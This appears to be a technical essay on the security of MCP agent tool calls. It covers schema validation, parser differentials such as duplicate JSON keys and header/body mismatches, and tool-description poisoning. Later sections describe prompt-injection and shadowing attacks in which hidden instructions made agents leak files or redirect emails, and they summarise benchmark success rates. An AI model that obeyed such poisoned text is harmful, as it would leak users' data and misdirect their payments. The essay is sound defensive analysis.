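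The cause is the dynamic reference, whose target depends on which schemas the validator has already passed through. Attouche and colleagues used it to store true-or-false variables. The validator enters one of two schemas for each variable, and that choice determines where later references to the variable lead. The keyword `allOf` requires every branch to succeed and `anyOf` requires at least one, so a schema can encode a logical statement of the form "for every value of the first variable there is a value of the second such that ...". A validator that tries every combination of *n* variables needs 2^*n* attempts, about a million for twenty variables, while the schema grows only in proportion to *n*. The data being checked can be as small as `null`.

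A well-designed validator finishes in polynomial time if the schema has no dynamic references or a bounded number of them. But in tests of a range of existing validators, many took exponential time even on these schemas.

Checking also takes polynomial time when the schema is fixed and only the data varies. This helps the bank's server, which uses its own schema and receives only the arguments from outside. It doesn't help a client that connects to an unknown server, because that server supplies both the schema and the results that the client should check against it.

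SEP-2106 therefore recommends that implementations cap a schema's depth, its number of subschemas or the time spent on each check, so that a hostile tool definition cannot tie up the client's processor. It also bans automatically fetching schemas from the network, because a hostile definition could otherwise make the host request addresses inside a company's private network or download enormous files. The ban is absolute, but the caps are only recommended and have no specified values, so one host may accept a definition that another rejects as too complex.

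MCP could also have left out dynamic references. They were originally designed to let people assemble JSON Schema's definition of itself from interchangeable parts, and few tools need anything like that. McBride and Hungerford argue against a private subset of the standard. OpenAPI, a format for describing web services, had one in version 3.0, and the resulting confusion led its maintainers to adopt JSON Schema in full in version 3.1. A subset that drops one obscure feature would probably cause less trouble than OpenAPI's did, but some standard validators would still need special settings.

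Richer schemas also make it harder to compare two versions of a tool. If the bank changes its schema, it will want to know whether the new one accepts every call the old one did. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a search for a counterexample, data that fits the old schema but not the new one. In the worst case the search takes exponential time, even for older versions of JSON Schema. Fast tools sometimes return no answer, and thorough ones are often too slow to be useful. The paper's algorithm is as efficient as the fast method wherever that method can prove compatibility, and keeps searching where it cannot. It handles almost all of the language in those older versions, but a 2020-12 schema needs translation first.

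Much of the software around MCP does not yet support the wider schemas. Hungerford's *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, from research-hub, tested 24 models on six tool schemas, with twenty trials for each combination. Most models followed most of the schemas, but Anthropic's API and OpenAI's older chat interface rejected any schema with `oneOf` at the top level before it reached the model. Neither the TypeScript nor the Python developer kit for MCP checks 2020-12 inputs faithfully unless the developer adds a suitable validator. A server that relies on the default may therefore publish one language and check a looser one, which is the mismatch that langsec warns about.

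### Is AI security a langsec problem?

*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) argues that language-theoretic security applies to AI systems because they use tools and produce structured outputs, where a model writes data in a set format. Developers tend to write parsers for model output piece by piece and run them alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker who can influence the model through prompt injection could make it write a malformed object that exploits a bug in the parser. Tools are also open to all the old attacks. If a database tool runs whatever SQL the model writes, an attacker can use prompt injection to get a malicious query run. The paper proposes confining the model to a safe sublanguage, much as Dejector does.

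Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed startup founders about their practices, but only five replied, and the paper calls the results anecdotal. Four of the five used structured outputs, and one had written a custom parser. Figures from Maitai, a company that routes requests to models, give a somewhat better idea of scale. About 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls. None of this shows how often attackers succeed by exploiting a parser. The title's claim is also broader than the argument, which works well for malformed output and badly confined queries but is less useful when a model is persuaded to make an ordinary call.

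### An agent language that stays checkable

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) applies langsec to messages between agents. The Common Business Communication Language has eight core message types, such as `tell` and `ask`, and agents can add vocabularies called dialects while they run. A logistics dialect might define `track-shipment` as a template that expands into a `tell` message to a tracking service. The definition is also a CBCL message, so one parser handles both definitions and ordinary messages.

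All CBCL messages, including those in new dialects, belong to a deterministic context-free language. Combining two deterministic languages can produce one that is not deterministic if a recognizer can't tell at the start which of them it is reading, so every message in a dialect begins with the word `lang` and the dialect's unique name. Templates may not refer to themselves, directly or through one another, and may not redefine the core message types. Each dialect must also declare resource limits of at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking. SEP-2106 suggests limits of the same kind but leaves the numbers to each implementer.

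O'Connor proved 176 theorems about the design in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They show that the parser always finishes, that it accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows, and that installing a permitted dialect keeps the whole language deterministic context-free. The version meant for practical use is a separate Rust program, which O'Connor tests against a parser extracted from the proofs.

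The drawback is that dialect templates cannot express some ordinary rules. They cannot add up the lines of an invoice, compute a checksum over other fields, flatten a list of arbitrary depth or require that a reply belong to an earlier message. An agent that needs such rules has to enforce them in its own code, which the proofs do not cover.

O'Connor's comparison with MCP is less convincing. O'Connor classes MCP as Turing-complete because a tool may run arbitrary code, but counts only the parser and the template expander for CBCL. By the standard applied to MCP, a CBCL agent with a code-running tool would also be Turing-complete. CBCL messages can also contain free text, as in `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`. The parser always handles such text as data, but if Bob is a language model, it might treat the text as an instruction.

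### Valid messages with bad intent

A langsec recognizer would accept the 900-euro call that the model writes if it obeys the memo in the stranger's one-cent payment. The model would write exactly the same arguments if the user had asked for that payment. Because the recognizer checks only the string, it must accept both calls or reject both. O'Connor acknowledges this limit for CBCL, which guarantees safe syntax but leaves the meaning of messages to the agents.

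Better parsing will not prevent failures of this kind, which include many of the serious failures of agents. Full recognition does limit the damage, because an attacker who controls the model can then do only what valid calls allow. Without it, the attacker might find a weird machine in the host and use it to read the host's files or take over its other connections.

Narrowing the language helps further, because the receiver can then reject more harmful messages as invalid. Dejector stops SQL injection by shrinking the set of valid queries. Similarly, the bank could let the tool pay only saved recipients, and the 900-euro call would fail validation. The user would then have to add each new recipient by a route the model does not control.

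The bank could also check the sequence of calls as well as each call. Von Hippel and Miyazono want such safeguards around tools, for example a cap on queries per second. The bank might forbid the agent to pay a new account after reading incoming memos. A checker needs very little memory to enforce that rule, and the rule would stop the stranger. It would also stop a user who looks through the month's transactions and then asks the agent to pay a new landlord.

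## When two programs read the same message differently

Checking incoming calls protects the bank only if the program that moves the money interprets each call the same way as the program that checked it. When two programs interpret the same message differently, security researchers call it a parser differential. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith trace the causes of eighteen examples in software ranging from phones to web servers.

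Comparing one program with its specification can reveal an ordinary parsing bug but may miss a parser differential, because each program can be defensible on its own. Android apps, for example, come in ZIP archives, and the ZIP format allows two files with the same name without defining which one to use. The part of Android that checked signatures and the part that installed apps chose different files, one using the first and the other using the last. Neither choice broke the format's rules, but the mismatch let an attacker add unsigned code to a signed app.

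Other differentials start with a bug. In a second Android case, the program that verified apps read a large length as a negative number and so checked the wrong bytes. The danger still came from the disagreement, because if the installer had made the same mistake, Android would at least have installed the bytes it had checked.

### Why agreement is hard to prove

Sassaman and colleagues point out that no general method can prove that two parsers always agree once the language they parse is more complex than the deterministic context-free languages.

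The reason is that no program can decide for every program whether it will finish. For any program with a fixed input, a complete record of its run can be written as one long string that lists the contents of memory after every step. Suppose grammar A accepts every string, and grammar B accepts every string except a correct record of the program running to its end. Grammar B can be context-free because it only has to match strings with at least one mistake, such as a step that does not follow from the one before.

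If the program never finishes, it has no complete record, so B accepts every string and the two grammars are equivalent. If it finishes, the grammars differ on exactly one string. A tool that could determine whether any two context-free grammars are equivalent could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which no tool can do.

For security, two parsers should also build the same structure from each string. Ali and Smith note that this stronger condition is decidable for all context-free grammars, even where the weaker condition of accepting the same strings is not. In practice the result helps little, because few parsers come with a grammar. Their rules are often scattered through the code, and one program that Ali and Smith looked at just searched its input for a keyword. Researchers therefore feed the same input to two parsers and compare their outputs. This finds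 many disagreements but cannot show that none remain.

Two programs can also parse a message into the same structure but give it different meanings. GitLab, a platform for storing code, had a front server that rewrote every PUT request, the type that uploads a file, before passing it to a back server. Attackers could send a POST request with an extra header that changed its type to PUT. The front server ignored that header and the back server applied it, so the upload skipped the rewriting.

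### Certificates and web requests

A website proves its identity with an X.509 certificate, which ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the name, then signs the certificate, and browsers rely on the signature. In *PKI Layer Cake* (2009), Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson found that the authority and the browser could read different names in the same certificate.

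An applicant for a certificate could put several names into a field meant for one. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, returned only the first name, Firefox's library accepted only the last, and Internet Explorer accepted them all. The owner of badguy.com could list that name first and a bank's name second. An authority that used OpenSSL would check only the first name and sign the certificate, and Internet Explorer would accept it for the bank. If the last name was an asterisk, Firefox accepted the certificate for every site.

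Another trick placed a zero byte inside a single name, between `www.bank.com` and `.badguy.com`. Some programs store a text's length in front of it, while others treat a zero byte as its end. Both conventions are common and reasonable. A certificate authority that read the whole name matched it to badguy.com, while a browser that stopped at the zero byte matched it to the bank.

HTTP request smuggling exploits a disagreement between servers about where a message ends. Many websites have a front server that collects requests from different users and passes them to a back server over one connection. HTTP/1.1 has two ways to mark the length of a request's body: a Content-Length header, and a "chunked" format that gives the length of each piece. If a request uses both and the servers follow different ones, the back server may end the request earlier than the front server does. The back server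 can then treat the leftover text as the start of the next user's request, even though the front server never checked that text as a separate request.

### One payment with two amounts

JSON allows the same name to appear twice in an object, but its standards don't define what that means. RFC 8259 recommends unique names and warns that software behaves unpredictably without them. A companion standard, ECMA-404, does not require unique names. A reader reported this difference as a contradiction in October 2025, and the report was rejected a day later (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025).

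In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013), who created JSON, regretted that it was too late to change the rule that names SHOULD be unique to a MUST. He suggested that parsers should reject repeated names, and that any parser that didn't must use the last one. RFC 8259 adopted neither suggestion.

Most JSON parsers take the last value when a name is repeated. But Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities* surveyed 49 parsers in 2021 and found seven that took the first. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), Go's standard parser ignored capitalization, so it treated `amount` and `AMOUNT` as repeats of one name, while almost every other parser treated them as two.

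Suppose the bank divides `send_payment` between two services. A control service checks the limits and records the payment, and a payment service moves the money. These arguments arrive:

```json
{
  "amount": 1000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "recipient": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount": 10
}
```

The control service's parser keeps the last amount. The service finds 10, which is within every limit, records a payment of 10 euros and forwards the original text. The payment service's parser keeps the first amount, so that service pays 1,000 euros.

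The bank's schema does not prevent this. A validator checks the object the parser produces, which has only one amount left, and 10 and 1,000 are both valid. The ban on additional fields does not help either, because `amount` is a permitted name.

Bishop Fox built a demonstration shop with the same fault. Its cart service, written in Python, read a quantity of 1, validated it against a schema and forwarded the original text to the payment service. That service, written in Go with a faster parser, read the quantity as −1. The shop charged $300 for goods listed on the receipt as worth $700.

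An agent's host may remove the second amount by accident. If the host parses the model's text into an object and writes a new message from it, that message usually contains only one amount. A host that forwards the text unchanged passes on both, and a malicious client can send any text.

### The same value twice in MCP

Remote MCP servers often sit behind load balancers, which spread requests over several servers, or gateways, which enforce limits. These machines used to have to parse a request's JSON body to learn which tool it called. SEP-2243, a proposal that became part of MCP in July 2026, copies selected values from the body into HTTP headers, the lines of text before the body.

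Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires every request to include the protocol version and the method in its headers, and every tool call to add the tool's name. A server can also mark arguments for copying, with the keyword `x-mcp-header` in its schema. If the bank marks `currency`, the headers of a payment include these lines:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_payment
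Mcp-Param-Currency: EUR
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

The body then repeats all four values. A gateway can now send euro payments to a European server without parsing JSON. But a dishonest client could write `list_payments` in the header and call `send_payment` in the body. A gateway that forbids payments would let the request through, and the server would send the payment. The proposal also warns that Model Context Protocol clients could use false headers to reach a less secure region or avoid a rate limit.

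Any server that processes the body must therefore compare the two copies. If they differ, it returns HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error with the code −32020. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes the body as the source of truth, but the server may not just follow the body when the copies differ, because the gateway has already acted on the header. A rule about which copy takes precedence works only if every program reads both, and the headers exist so that gateways don't have to read the body.

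The other rules keep the comparison itself unambiguous:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The server rejects a call if the body contains a value whose required header is missing. | A client hides a value from the gateway by leaving out the header. |
| The client omits the header if the argument is absent or `null`. | One program reads the text "null" where another finds no value. |
| Two arguments may not use header names that differ only in capitals. | Two arguments compete for one header, because HTTP ignores capitals in header names. |
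| Only text, true-or-false values and integers between −2^53 + 1 and 2^53 − 1 may have headers. | Programs round a number or write it differently. |
| A copied argument has a fixed place in the schema, outside lists, references and alternatives such as `oneOf`. | The client and the server take the value from different places. |
| The client uses Base64, an encoding made up of plain characters, for line breaks, outer spaces and non-ASCII text. | A line break starts a false header, or a program trims a space and changes the value. |
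| The client also encodes plain text that already looks like an encoded value. | One program decodes text that another takes literally. |

The bank cannot copy `amount` into a header while the schema gives it the type `number`. If a tool's definition breaks the rules for `x-mcp-header`, the client must drop that tool but keep the server's other tools. A mismatch may only mean that the client has an old schema, so the client should fetch the current tool list and try again.

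Gateways could instead parse the body themselves, but Sassaman and colleagues explain that a second program reading the same traffic protects a server only if it interprets everything the way the server does. This brings back the equivalence problem, which is much harder than comparing two short values.

Servers that use older versions of MCP do not make this comparison, so a gateway that enforces policy based on headers should reject requests with an old version number or none. A client that writes another customer's identifier in both places will pass the comparison, so the server has to check the client's permissions separately. A match also does not settle the case of repeated names, because the server compares the header with whichever value its own parser returned.

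The rules also had to become consistent with each other. SEP-2243's test tables, in a copy from May 2026, required servers to accept the marker for Base64 text when the marker was in capitals, while the current specification requires lower case. The tables also disallowed copied arguments inside nested objects, which the specification allows. If one developer followed the tables and another followed the specification, their programs could treat the same message differently even though both developers had followed an official text.

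Tool results can also contain the same data twice. A tool that returns structured data should also return it as text for older clients. The Model Context Protocol specification defines no check like `HeaderMismatch` to confirm that the two versions agree. If the structured data lists a payment of 10 and the text lists 1,000, the host may display one amount while the model uses the other.

### Schema versions and human readers

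JSON Schema exists in several versions. MCP assumes 2020-12 unless a schema names another, such as the older draft-07. Validators normally skip keywords they do not know, and SEP-2243 relies on this to let older validators ignore `x-mcp-header` without harm. But a validator can also skip a constraint because it does not know the keyword.

Suppose the bank's schema uses `oneOf` to offer a choice between an account number and a saved contact, and `unevaluatedProperties: false` to forbid all other fields. If the model adds a `date` field, a 2020-12 validator and a draft-07 validator can each follow their own version of the standard correctly and still disagree. The 2020-12 validator rejects the call, while the draft-07 validator accepts it because draft-07 doesn't define `unevaluatedProperties`, so the validator ignores that keyword.

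Vendors also differ, since some of the interfaces Hungerford tested reject a top-level `oneOf`. A host could remove the keyword to avoid this, but the model would then receive a looser definition than the one the server enforces. It might leave out the recipient and get an error for a call that fits the definition it was given.

People can also read a message differently from how programs do. Ali and Smith report that in 2022, attackers gave a file inside a PDF a name that began "has been verified". The PDF reader inserted the name into its warning, which made the warning look like confirmation that the file had been verified. Unicode characters that control text direction can make source code look harmless on the screen while the computer runs something else.

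An MCP tool can have both a display `title` and a description. A host might show the user only the title "Check balance" while the model reads a description of a tool that sends money. A reviewer who sees only the title cannot notice tool poisoning. Confirmation screens can mislead users in the same way. If the screen in the payment example uses a parser that keeps the last amount, the user approves 10 euros, but the bank may pay 1,000.

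### One form and one parse

A strict protocol can reduce differences in interpretation by allowing only one spelling of each value, the canonical form. JSON permits `10`, `10.0` and `1e1` for the same number, and programs may round long decimals differently. The bank could require amounts as text with exactly two decimal places and no unnecessary leading zeros, so that `"10.00"` is the only way to write ten euros. A simple pattern in the schema can enforce this and would reject the ambiguous `"1.050"`. Because the amount would be text, it could also have its own header.

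The server should reject other spellings, since converting them can create a new difference in how two programs read a message. Ali and Smith describe a product from the company F5 in which two servers each converted web addresses to a standard form but treated semicolons differently. As a result, the front server approved an address that the back server turned into the path of a protected file.

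If parsers reject messages with repeated names, they don't have to choose between the first value and the last. Bishop Fox recommends that parsers treat repeated names as a fatal error, but developers can't always turn this on. In June 2025, Go's standard parser had no such setting, though a proposed replacement rejected repeated names by default. In the meantime, Trail of Bits offered a stricter wrapper, but it had to parse the input twice and still missed names repeated with exactly the same capitalization.

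If the control service records the payment before a stricter payment service refuses it, the bank's books contain a payment that never took place. That error is better than losing 990 euros, but the bank should reject the message before any service acts on it.

After that check, the control service can serialize the object it examined and forward the result instead of the original text. The check must come first because some libraries keep repeated names when they serialize an object. Bishop Fox found one that returned the last value for a repeated name but wrote out both values when it serialized the object.

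Inside a host, the confirmation screen, the log and the outgoing call can all use a single parse. The bank and the host belong to different companies and cannot share a parser as easily, so they depend on the protocol to define one reading and rule out everything else.

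## Whether natural-language tool descriptions recreate these vulnerabilities

A protocol can define a single reading for a number or a header, but not for a tool description. The server's developer writes it in ordinary prose, and its effect depends on which model the host runs. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, regard this free text as a route for attackers, because anyone who controls text that the model reads can influence what the agent does. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

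1. A tool description is input from another party.
2. No recognizer can separate acceptable descriptions from unacceptable ones.
3. The model that reads a description can act on what it reads.
4. So whoever writes a description can influence actions beyond the tool it describes.

Suppose a user connects one host to their bank's server and to a weather server by an unknown developer. The weather tool has no access to the bank account, but if the argument is sound, the person who wrote the tool's description can still affect payments.

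### Text from another party

The weather server's description clearly comes from outside, but the bank's might not if the bank also built the host. Outside text also enters a definition in places other than the main description. As Shen and colleagues point out, each field in an input schema can have its own description, like the one for `recipient` in the bank's tool, and the model reads those too.

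The developer can also change the text after the user has approved it. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server's list of tools change, and it recommends, but does not require, that servers notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. Each time a host requests the list, it may therefore receive descriptions that the user has not approved.

### No grammar for acceptable prose

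A program can check that a description is a well-formed JSON string. To check more than that, it would need a definition of an acceptable description, and nobody has one. An obvious approach is to look for descriptions that contain orders, and *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) suggests scanning for suspicious commands and removing them.

Honest descriptions also contain orders, such as the bank's instruction to check with the user before sending more than 1,000. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that a poisoned description works best if it has a condition, an action and a plausible reason. The bank's rule already has a condition and an action, and a few words about preventing fraud would supply the reason. The rule is acceptable because the bank is entitled to set conditions for its own payments, which a scanner can't determine from the text.

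Even a checker built for a narrower task raised many false alarms. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, designed it to find developers' mistakes, such as putting security rules in descriptions or leaving destination fields unrestricted. In 24 test cases, it found all 12 mistakes but also reported one in 9 of the 12 cases that had none.

A recognizer is possible if the set of acceptable descriptions is finite, because a host can compare each description with a list of approved texts and reject any that isn't on it. So the claim that no recognizer exists is true only of open-ended prose, which MCP allows.

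### Acting on what it reads

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the first public account of tool poisoning, demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a popular coding assistant. Researchers at the security company put hidden instructions in the description of a tool for adding numbers. The agent read private files on the user's machine and sent their contents to the server in an extra argument. Cursor showed the user a confirmation screen for the call, but the screen hid most of what the agent was sending.

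In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious one. A tool description on the malicious server redirected emails the agent sent through the trusted server's tool, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attacker's tool never has to run, so restricting what it may do doesn't prevent the attack. The attack uses only tools the user already trusts, similar to how a weird machine uses only code already in the program.

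These demonstrations show that the writer of one tool's description can influence calls to another tool. They involved one host and a few prepared descriptions, so they do not measure how often such attacks work. Shen and colleagues mention community reports of poisoned descriptions in two public registries of MCP servers, but give no count when describing the evidence.

### How often poisoning works

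For the MCPTox benchmark, Wang, Gao and colleagues took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models. Each case pairs an innocent request with a poisoned tool. The researchers placed the poisoned definition in the model's instructions beside the server's genuine tools, sent the request and recorded the tool calls the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned definition.

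Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of cases, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. In the bank example, the model would choose the right tool and amount but the wrong recipient. Models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was less than 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the text.

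Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results support this for reasoning, since switching it on raised the rate for all four Qwen3 models, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8b version. The pattern for size is less clear, since Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the 8b version, and the 235b version was less vulnerable than the 32b. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

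Wang, Gao and colleagues also took malicious instructions that another benchmark, InjecAgent, had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. These attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers think the model ignored the instructions because they did not specify when to act, and because a description is less prominent than a result that has just arrived. An attacker evidently has to connect the instruction to something the user is likely to request.

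Hao and Tan tested four OpenAI models on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, completing 2,579 of 2,592 attempted runs. Poisoned definitions succeeded in 22.6% of completed runs, compared with 34.5% for malicious servers and 38.7% for instructions hidden in images. Hao and Tan required more evidence of success than MCPTox does. They counted an attack as successful only if a log linked the attacker's text to a forbidden action, such as sending a confidential email to the attacker, and they did not accept the agent's own reports of its behaviour as evidence.

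### What counts as a successful attack

Attack success rates depend heavily on the scoring rules. Ahmed and Abbas (2026) discovered this in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* when they audited their own experiment, which compared clean and poisoned tool text in 10,200 runs on four small open models. Their scoring program took into account whether the text was poisoned. If an agent made two authorised calls and did what the user wanted, the program could score the run as harmless with clean text and as a successful attack with poisoned text.

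The number of runs was also misleading, because the models always chose the most likely token and so gave identical outputs for identical requests. The 10,200 runs contained only 180 distinct requests, from 15 tasks. The original program had labelled 70 of those requests as successful or attempted attacks in its two main categories, but 58 of the 70 were ordinary authorised work.

After the correction, three requests still ended with the agent sending a protected note to an unauthorised destination. In a fourth, the agent sent a weather report there. All four involved poisoned text and the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another 84 requests, including all 45 to a Mistral model, produced output that did not meet the experiment's rules for a valid call. Ahmed and Abbas do not count these as resistance, because the output does not show how the model would have behaved if the software had been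 able to parse it.

| Study | Evidence of success | Excluded from the rate | Result for poisoned descriptions or definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | The model writes a harmful call to a genuine tool | Invalid outputs | 36.5% on average across 20 model settings |
| Hao and Tan | A log links the poisoned text to a forbidden action | Four runs that ended in errors | 22.6% of 860 runs |
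| Ahmed and Abbas, corrected | Protected text reaches an unauthorised destination | Four control requests that offered only one tool | 2 of 56 requests |

The third protected note in Ahmed and Abbas's experiment leaked when they poisoned a separate summary of the tools' capabilities, which is not a standard part of MCP. They warn against using so few cases to estimate how often attacks succeed elsewhere.

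MCPTox excludes invalid outputs, which can greatly raise the attack success rate. If 40 of 100 outputs are invalid and 30 are successful attacks, the rate is 50%, compared with 30% if every output is counted. MCPTox also counts an attack as a failure if the model calls the poisoned tool itself, even though its description has plainly influenced the model. These cases made up 18.9% of failed attacks. The benchmark stops once the model writes a call, so it cannot show whether a user or server would have blocked that call.

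Hao and Tan's log-based scoring avoids some of these problems, but their 864 attempts at tool poisoning used only 72 distinct prompts, each run three times on each of four models. Together the studies give good evidence that descriptions can redirect agents, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### What a hardened server proves

Hao and Tan also built two versions of each test server. The baseline version had security rules in its descriptions and accepted any destination. The hardened version removed those rules from the descriptions and added lists of permitted destinations, checks in the server's code, and detailed logs. These changes added only 27 lines of code on average and removed all 29 faults that an automatic code check had found.

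The attack tests gave mixed results:

| Task | Baseline | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Email | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

With 36 runs listed for each task, the increase for documents is at most six runs and may be chance. The hardening may also have changed the agent's behaviour unexpectedly. Either way, passing the code check did not guarantee a safer agent.

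Because Hao and Tan made all the changes together, their results cannot show whether better descriptions helped. A list of permitted destinations could have stopped every email attack by itself. To separate the effects, they would need many more runs and eight versions of each server, one for each combination of descriptions, lists and server checks.

One of their smaller tests suggests that the server checks mattered. An image contained the attacker's destination, and the baseline agent sent its message there in all five runs. The hardened agent also read the image and sent a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker. The bank could get similar protection by restricting payments to saved recipients. Rewriting its own tool description would not protect it from the weather server's description.

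### How far the comparison with langsec goes

In tool poisoning, as in the older attacks, a program treats someone else's data as an instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C, then a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describing SQL injection as one example of this recurring problem.

Tool descriptions also produce something like a parser differential, because models respond differently to the same text. The same poisoned descriptions often succeeded against o1-mini but rarely against Qwen3-14b, and one model's response could change when its reasoning mode was switched on. A reviewer who tests a description on one model therefore learns little about how another will respond.

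Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as part of the query. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt. A poisoned tool description breaks no rule of English or JSON, and a model that obeys it is following instructions in text, as its makers trained it to do.

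MCP software has ordinary bugs as well. For example, CVE-2025-6514 let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine by supplying a specially made web address. Developers can fix such a bug in the code, but no single line of code makes a model follow a poisoned description. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

Training can give a model a defence that conventional parsers lack, by making it less likely to follow certain text. One variation of MCPTox labelled the malicious instructions as important. This slightly increased the average attack success rate, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the success rate of attacks on arguments fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. When another variation instead added an order to disregard earlier instructions, that rate was 53.7%. The model may have learned to reject one familiar kind of wording without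 becoming much more cautious about the action itself. Unlike a recognizer, which applies the same rule to every input, a model may resist an attack only when it is phrased in certain ways.

The programmer Simon Willison relates tool poisoning to the "confused deputy", an established term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. Shen and colleagues therefore go too far in considering it a new class of attack with no direct equivalent in traditional software security. Unlike earlier cases, the program takes instructions in ordinary language, so nobody can write a grammar that excludes the malicious ones. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the advice that follows from this, which is to treat models as "confusable deputies" and limit the damage their output can do.

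### What free text contributes

Removing descriptions would also remove much of what makes a tool protocol useful. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, writes that early digital assistants worked from a fixed list of services, user intentions and fields, so adding a service usually meant collecting and labelling more training data. In 2019 Google introduced a dataset of over 20,000 conversations that gave the model a description of each service in ordinary language, so that one model could handle services that were not in its training data. MCP tools rely on the same ability to use an unfamiliar service from its description.

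Many descriptions are poor, however. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 public MCP servers in March 2025 and used a language model to look for mismatches between descriptions and code. They report repeated tool names in 7,894 cases (about 73% of the collection). They also found 3,449 cases where a description misstated a parameter's meaning and 3,093 with no description of what the tool returns.

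Tool names repeat mostly because different servers use the same generic labels, such as `read_file`. This doesn't break MCP's rules, which recommend unique names only within each server. The host should distinguish tools that share a name, for example by adding a prefix, but the model still needs their descriptions to choose the one that suits the task.

A tool description that misstates what a parameter means can do as much harm as an attack. Suppose the bank's description says that `amount` is in euros, but its code expects cents. The model writes 10 to send ten euros, the schema accepts it, and Anna receives ten cents. No validator can detect the error, because 10 and 1000 are both valid amounts.

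To measure the effect of better writing, Wang, Li and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job. They rewrote the description of one server in each group and replaced all the tool names with random identifiers. In 1,000 requests, GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The rate was highest for short, vague requests, at 78%.

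In a separate test, clearly explaining the tool's purpose and when to use it raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accurate details raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%, but more concise wording made little difference.

These results come from a single model. The 20% is a theoretical figure, and Wang, Li and colleagues do not report how often the model chose the same servers before they rewrote the descriptions. They also did not test whether the chosen tool completed the task. Still, wording alone produced a large shift in selection. This supports rewriting descriptions, but it also means a dishonest developer could attract requests the same way, without hidden instructions or a better tool.

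### Alternatives to unrestricted prose

A controlled vocabulary would replace descriptions with terms from an agreed list. Modern models would not need retraining for each new term, but developers would have to wait for somebody to approve terms for new kinds of tools. A short vocabulary for a tool's effects seems more practical than one for everything a tool might do. For example, most tools either read or change something, and some send data to outsiders.

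The annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are a small vocabulary of this kind. The MCP blog post on annotations describes how a host could run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. It also quotes a proposal to record whether a tool reads private data, handles untrusted content or can send data out, so that the host would refuse to let one compromised task combine all three. An MCP interest group is working on annotations, and a separate proposal, SEP-1913, would add some for trust and sensitivity.

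A fixed field can hold false information only about the property it describes, so a true-or-false field cannot contain an instruction about payments. This protection disappears if the host also gives the model the free-text description, which the model usually needs to use an unfamiliar tool. Tests that compare descriptions with enumerated values can show how much of that text the model doesn't need.

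Reviewed registries keep natural-language descriptions but restrict who can publish them. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, draw a lesson from browser extensions and the code package registries npm and PyPI. These systems began very open, but malicious packages forced their operators to introduce stronger signing, checks on publishers and reputation systems. An MCP registry could do the same and have people read each description. Review would cause delays and miss some attacks, particularly if a text affects only certain models. Reviewers also need to see the same definitions that users will receive. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the July 2026 revision forbids tool lists that vary between connections, which helps a little, though a dishonest server could ignore the rule.

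A server can also change a tool's definition after it has been approved. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the host stores a hash (a short value that changes if the text does) of the approved definition and blocks the tool if the server sends a different one, until someone has reviewed it. In langsec terms, the host has a recognizer for a language whose only string is the approved definition. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that looks for both poisoned descriptions and changes after approval.

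Pinning slows honest maintenance. If the bank corrects its description from euros to cents, hosts will keep the wrong version or lose the tool until somebody approves the change. Pinning also covers only the text, so a remote server can change what its code does while the definition stays the same. A signature on the definition can prove that it came from the weather developer and that nobody altered it in transit, but the developer may be the attacker.

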